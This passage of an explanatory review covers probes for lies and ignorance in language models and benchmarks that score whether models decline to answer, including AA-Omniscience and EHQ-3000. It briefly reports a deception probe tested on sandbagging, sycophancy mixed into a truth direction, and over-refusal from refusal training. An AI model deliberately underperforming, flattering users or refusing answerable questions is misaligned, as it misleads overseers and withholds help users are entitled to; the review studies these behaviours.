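This answers part of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, because failure on new material does not prove that the model lacks a general representation of truth. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something similar in a smaller Llama model. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Restricting the probe to a small set of features raised this to 0.832, but choosing those features required labelled examples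 of sandbagging. When another language model chose them from descriptions alone, the AUROC was only 0.662. A developer who does not know what kind of falsehood to expect would also have to choose features without labelled examples.

Ying and colleagues' reply does not apply to associated errors. Their probes were almost perfect on the type of material they were trained on and failed only on other types. Cheang and colleagues' probes did poorly on associated errors even when trained on them, so more varied training data may not help.

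The general direction also worked poorly for changing answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Steering along directions specific to one subject raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the ratio itself by about 5% and 7%. The gains came mostly on questions where the model already favoured the correct answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would make it less effective on a purely factual test.

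### Lies and ignorance

Detecting a lie and detecting ignorance are different tasks, though much of this research treats them together. When a model lies or has hidden knowledge, it contains information that contradicts its answer, and a probe might find that information. If the model doesn't know the correct answer, there is none to find, so a detector has to pick up weak recall instead.

Some probes test directly for ignorance. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared activations for known and unknown questions in several languages. In every language, they found the signal that distinguishes the two in the middle to middle-upper layers. Cheang and colleagues' results on unassociated errors also suggest that probes can detect ignorance well, at least for short questions about named subjects.

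When a model makes an associated error, it isn't concealing a correct answer, and its recall isn't weak. A probe for lies may therefore detect no contradiction, and a probe for ignorance may detect a strong memory. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking such answers against outside sources.

All of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of December 2026. Burns and colleagues' models date from 2022 or earlier, and most of the later studies used models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The largest models were Chinchilla, from 2022, and Llama-3.3-70B, from 2024. None of the studies tested a model trained to reason at length before answering. Larger models may represent truth more clearly, but outside researchers can't check this in commercial systems whose activations they can't access.

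## Tests of whether models decline to answer

A model's confidence scores or activations may show that it lacks an answer, but a user benefits only if the model then declines or adds a caveat. Whether it does so depends partly on how developers train and grade it.

### Grading and guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

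The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces such errors first to pretraining. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to memorise each one. For arbitrary facts like these, the team proved that a calibrated model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination is still avoidable, because a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never makes such an error.

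Later training could therefore teach a model to decline, but most tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while declining scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever *p* is above 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

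Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the instructions, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, though the paper prints 2. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score.

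Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because a model otherwise has no information about how much caution a test requires. They also want it added to the main benchmarks, arguing that separate hallucination tests would have little effect while developers compete on scores that reward guessing.

The argument shows which behaviour maximises a score, but it doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper from MIT, offers some support. It reports that using a right-or-wrong reward to train a model to reason often worsens its calibration and leads to more wrong answers in other subjects.

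OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is ahead on accuracy alone, but with one point for each correct answer and a penalty of one point per error, it scores −51 and the newer model −4. Declining every question would score 0, which is better than either.

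### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also deducts one point for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, and the total ranges from −100 to 100. The penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' formula. When the test launched in November, it had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software.

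The company also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on it, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

In early November 2026, the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of answers correct and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 22% of the model's responses were wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of the responses that were not correct that were wrong, here 22/32, or about 69%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 65% and 73%.

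A rate of 69% means that when Fable 5.1 didn't produce the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. It doesn't mean that 69% of all its answers were false. The rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly. If Fable 5.1 had correctly answered the 10% of questions it declined, its accuracy would have risen to 78%, but its hallucination rate would have risen to 100%, because all its other responses were wrong.

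Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%. The table compares the models and marks derived figures with "about". The last row applies the three-point penalty for a 75% threshold.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |
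| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable 5.1 is the better model only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. The last row describes its behaviour on this test and may understate what it can do, because it might decline more often if its instructions stated a high penalty.

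Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the same board, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, which means its accuracy was at most about 48%. Argon must therefore have declined or only partly answered at least about half of the questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate on the older version, which implies that about 7.5% of all its responses were wrong. GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate, which implies that about 19% of its responses were wrong. Their net scores were almost the same, at 42 and 43.

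*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. It therefore answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. Argon's share of wrong answers was about 33 percentage points lower, while its share of correct answers was only 4 points lower. This suggests that Argon declines mostly when it would have been wrong. But Argon may know more than the earlier model, in which case it is withholding more correct answers than the comparison shows.

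A model can easily have a low hallucination rate without being able to recognise what it doesn't know. A program that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. That score would have ranked fourth at the launch in 2025, when all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. In June 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

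The number of refusals doesn't show whether the model could have answered the questions it declined. To find out, a tester would have to ask those questions again without the option to decline and count the correct answers. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that some answers would be correct, since the models in their study answered more questions correctly when they didn't have that option.

### Questions chosen to be beyond a model

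Another approach is to choose questions that a model should not be able to answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a set called EHQ-3000, with 750 questions of each of four kinds:

- Questions about people, places, works and ideas that the team invented.
- Questions about events after the model's training data ends.
- Questions about real but very obscure facts.
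- Questions about a document from which the team had removed the answer.

Except for the first kind, these questions have definite answers, unlike the unanswerable ones in SelfAware. A program sorted each response into one of four classes: a refusal, a hedged answer, an unqualified correct answer or an unqualified wrong answer. The team calculated three scores between 0 and 1. Restraint is the share of responses that were refusals or hedged answers. Avoidance of falsehood is 1 minus the share that were unqualified wrong answers. Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error on unqualified answers, using the confidence the model gave afterwards. The composite score weights these three at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, respectively.

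For Claude Sonnet 5, the composite was 0.30 × 0.737 + 0.45 × 0.840 + 0.25 × 0.857, or about 0.81. This was the highest score among the 14 models in the main analysis, and GPT-4o mini had the lowest, 0.31. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of falsehood | Calibration | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
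| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Models that declined to answer more often were not reliably better calibrated. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more often than any other model, but its calibration was ordinary. GPT-5.4 mini answered most questions and had the second-best calibration. The correlation between declining and calibration was 0.33, but with only 14 models, the 95% interval ran from −0.20 to 0.67, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one.

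Models' scores also depended on the kind of question. Models that did well on invented subjects tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95. Scores on questions about documents showed no clear relationship to the others. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented subjects and first on documents, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first on invented subjects and eleventh on documents. Many commercial systems have a model answer from retrieved documents. Their developers can't assume that a model that declines to describe a made-up institute will also report that a figure is missing from a contract.

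The study could check for blanket refusal only on the questions about documents. The team restored the missing text and asked the same questions again. Over 3,624 pairs, models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the answer was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there. They did both in 95.8% of pairs. The other three kinds of question had no matching answerable versions, so a high restraint score on them could reflect either good judgement or a habit of declining.

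The models gave unqualified correct answers to 23.6% of the obscure questions. Refusing to answer those questions might have concealed knowledge the models had, but it would still have raised the restraint score.

Şenol and colleagues also had two people label 560 responses by hand. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After the team settled the disagreements, the program's kappa against the human labels was only 0.41 for the four classes and 0.67 for the simpler choice between holding back and answering. The program understated restraint by 0.139 on average, and by less for the four Claude models than for the rest. This favours Claude in the ranking, although these models also took the top four places under the human labels. The order of the models is therefore better supported than the size of the gaps between them.

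The study excluded responses for which the provider reported reasoning tokens, the text a model generates before its answer, so its results describe models that answer immediately. Most leading systems of 2026 reason first, and Ren and colleagues found that reasoning can make a model worse at recognising its limits.

### Invented names and specific answers

EHQ-3000 measures only behaviour, so it can't show whether a model that invents an answer had any internal sign that the subject was unfamiliar. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) examined behaviour and looked for such a sign in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

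The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say as much as is needed but only what they have grounds for. Someone who doesn't know which town the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in might say "somewhere in Australia", which is less informative than naming the town but more useful than refusing to answer.

The team took facts about birthplaces, company headquarters, broadcasters, musical genres and similar subjects from Wikidata, then had another language model replace the real names with invented ones of a similar background. In a search of the training data for a sample of names, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name appeared 0 to 2 times.

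A linear probe on the activations at the end of the name could distinguish real names from invented ones. Its AUROC was above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters, and it worked best on layers just before the middle of the network. A second probe, on the activations just before the answer, could predict whether the model would give a specific or general answer.

The models nevertheless gave mostly specific answers about invented names, such as a town of birth, which can't be correct for a person who doesn't exist. To check whether a model gave such an answer only because its first word had committed it to one, the team compared the probabilities it assigned to prewritten completions, some specific and wrong, others general and correct, such as "his hometown". The smaller models assigned higher probabilities to the general completions, but the larger ones, whose activations best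 separated real from invented names, favored the specific completions, and did so more strongly when the prompt contained more background.

These results show that a model can have usable information about its ignorance without acting on it. It is less clear how far they apply to commercial assistants. Pythia models were trained only to continue text, not to decline questions. Encyclopedias and news articles rarely say that someone was born "in a region of his country", so this training should produce a preference for specific completions. Telling real names from invented ones is also an easy version of the problem, similar to detecting unassociated errors, which Cheang and colleagues' probes did well.

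### Training models to hold back

If the information is already in the model, further training might connect it to the model's answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a confidence term to the usual reward for correct answers. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 for a correct answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The second term is the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence gets −0.01. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. The team reports that this training improved both accuracy and calibration.

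It doesn't teach a model to decline, however. At the best choice of *q*, the expected reward is *p*², which is never below zero, so even a weak guess is worth making if the model gives it a low *q*. A developer would still have to choose a cut-off below which the system withholds the answer, but could change it for each use without retraining the model.

Training a model to refuse builds the cut-off between answering and declining directly into its behaviour. The drawback is over-refusal, where the model declines questions it would have answered correctly. Whether the training is worthwhile despite this depends on how often the model was right to begin with.

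If a model would get 50 of 100 questions right and make unassociated errors on the other 50, refusing at the rates in Cheang and colleagues' experiment (82% for such errors and 29.5% for correct answers) would leave it with about 35 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, its net score would rise from 0 to about 26. A model that would get 80 right and 20 wrong would keep about 56 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, and its net score would fall from 60 to about 53. With a three-point penalty, the second model's score would instead rise from 20 to about 46. These figures assume unassociated errors, which are the easiest to detect. If the errors were associated, the model would give up correct answers at least as readily as wrong ones.
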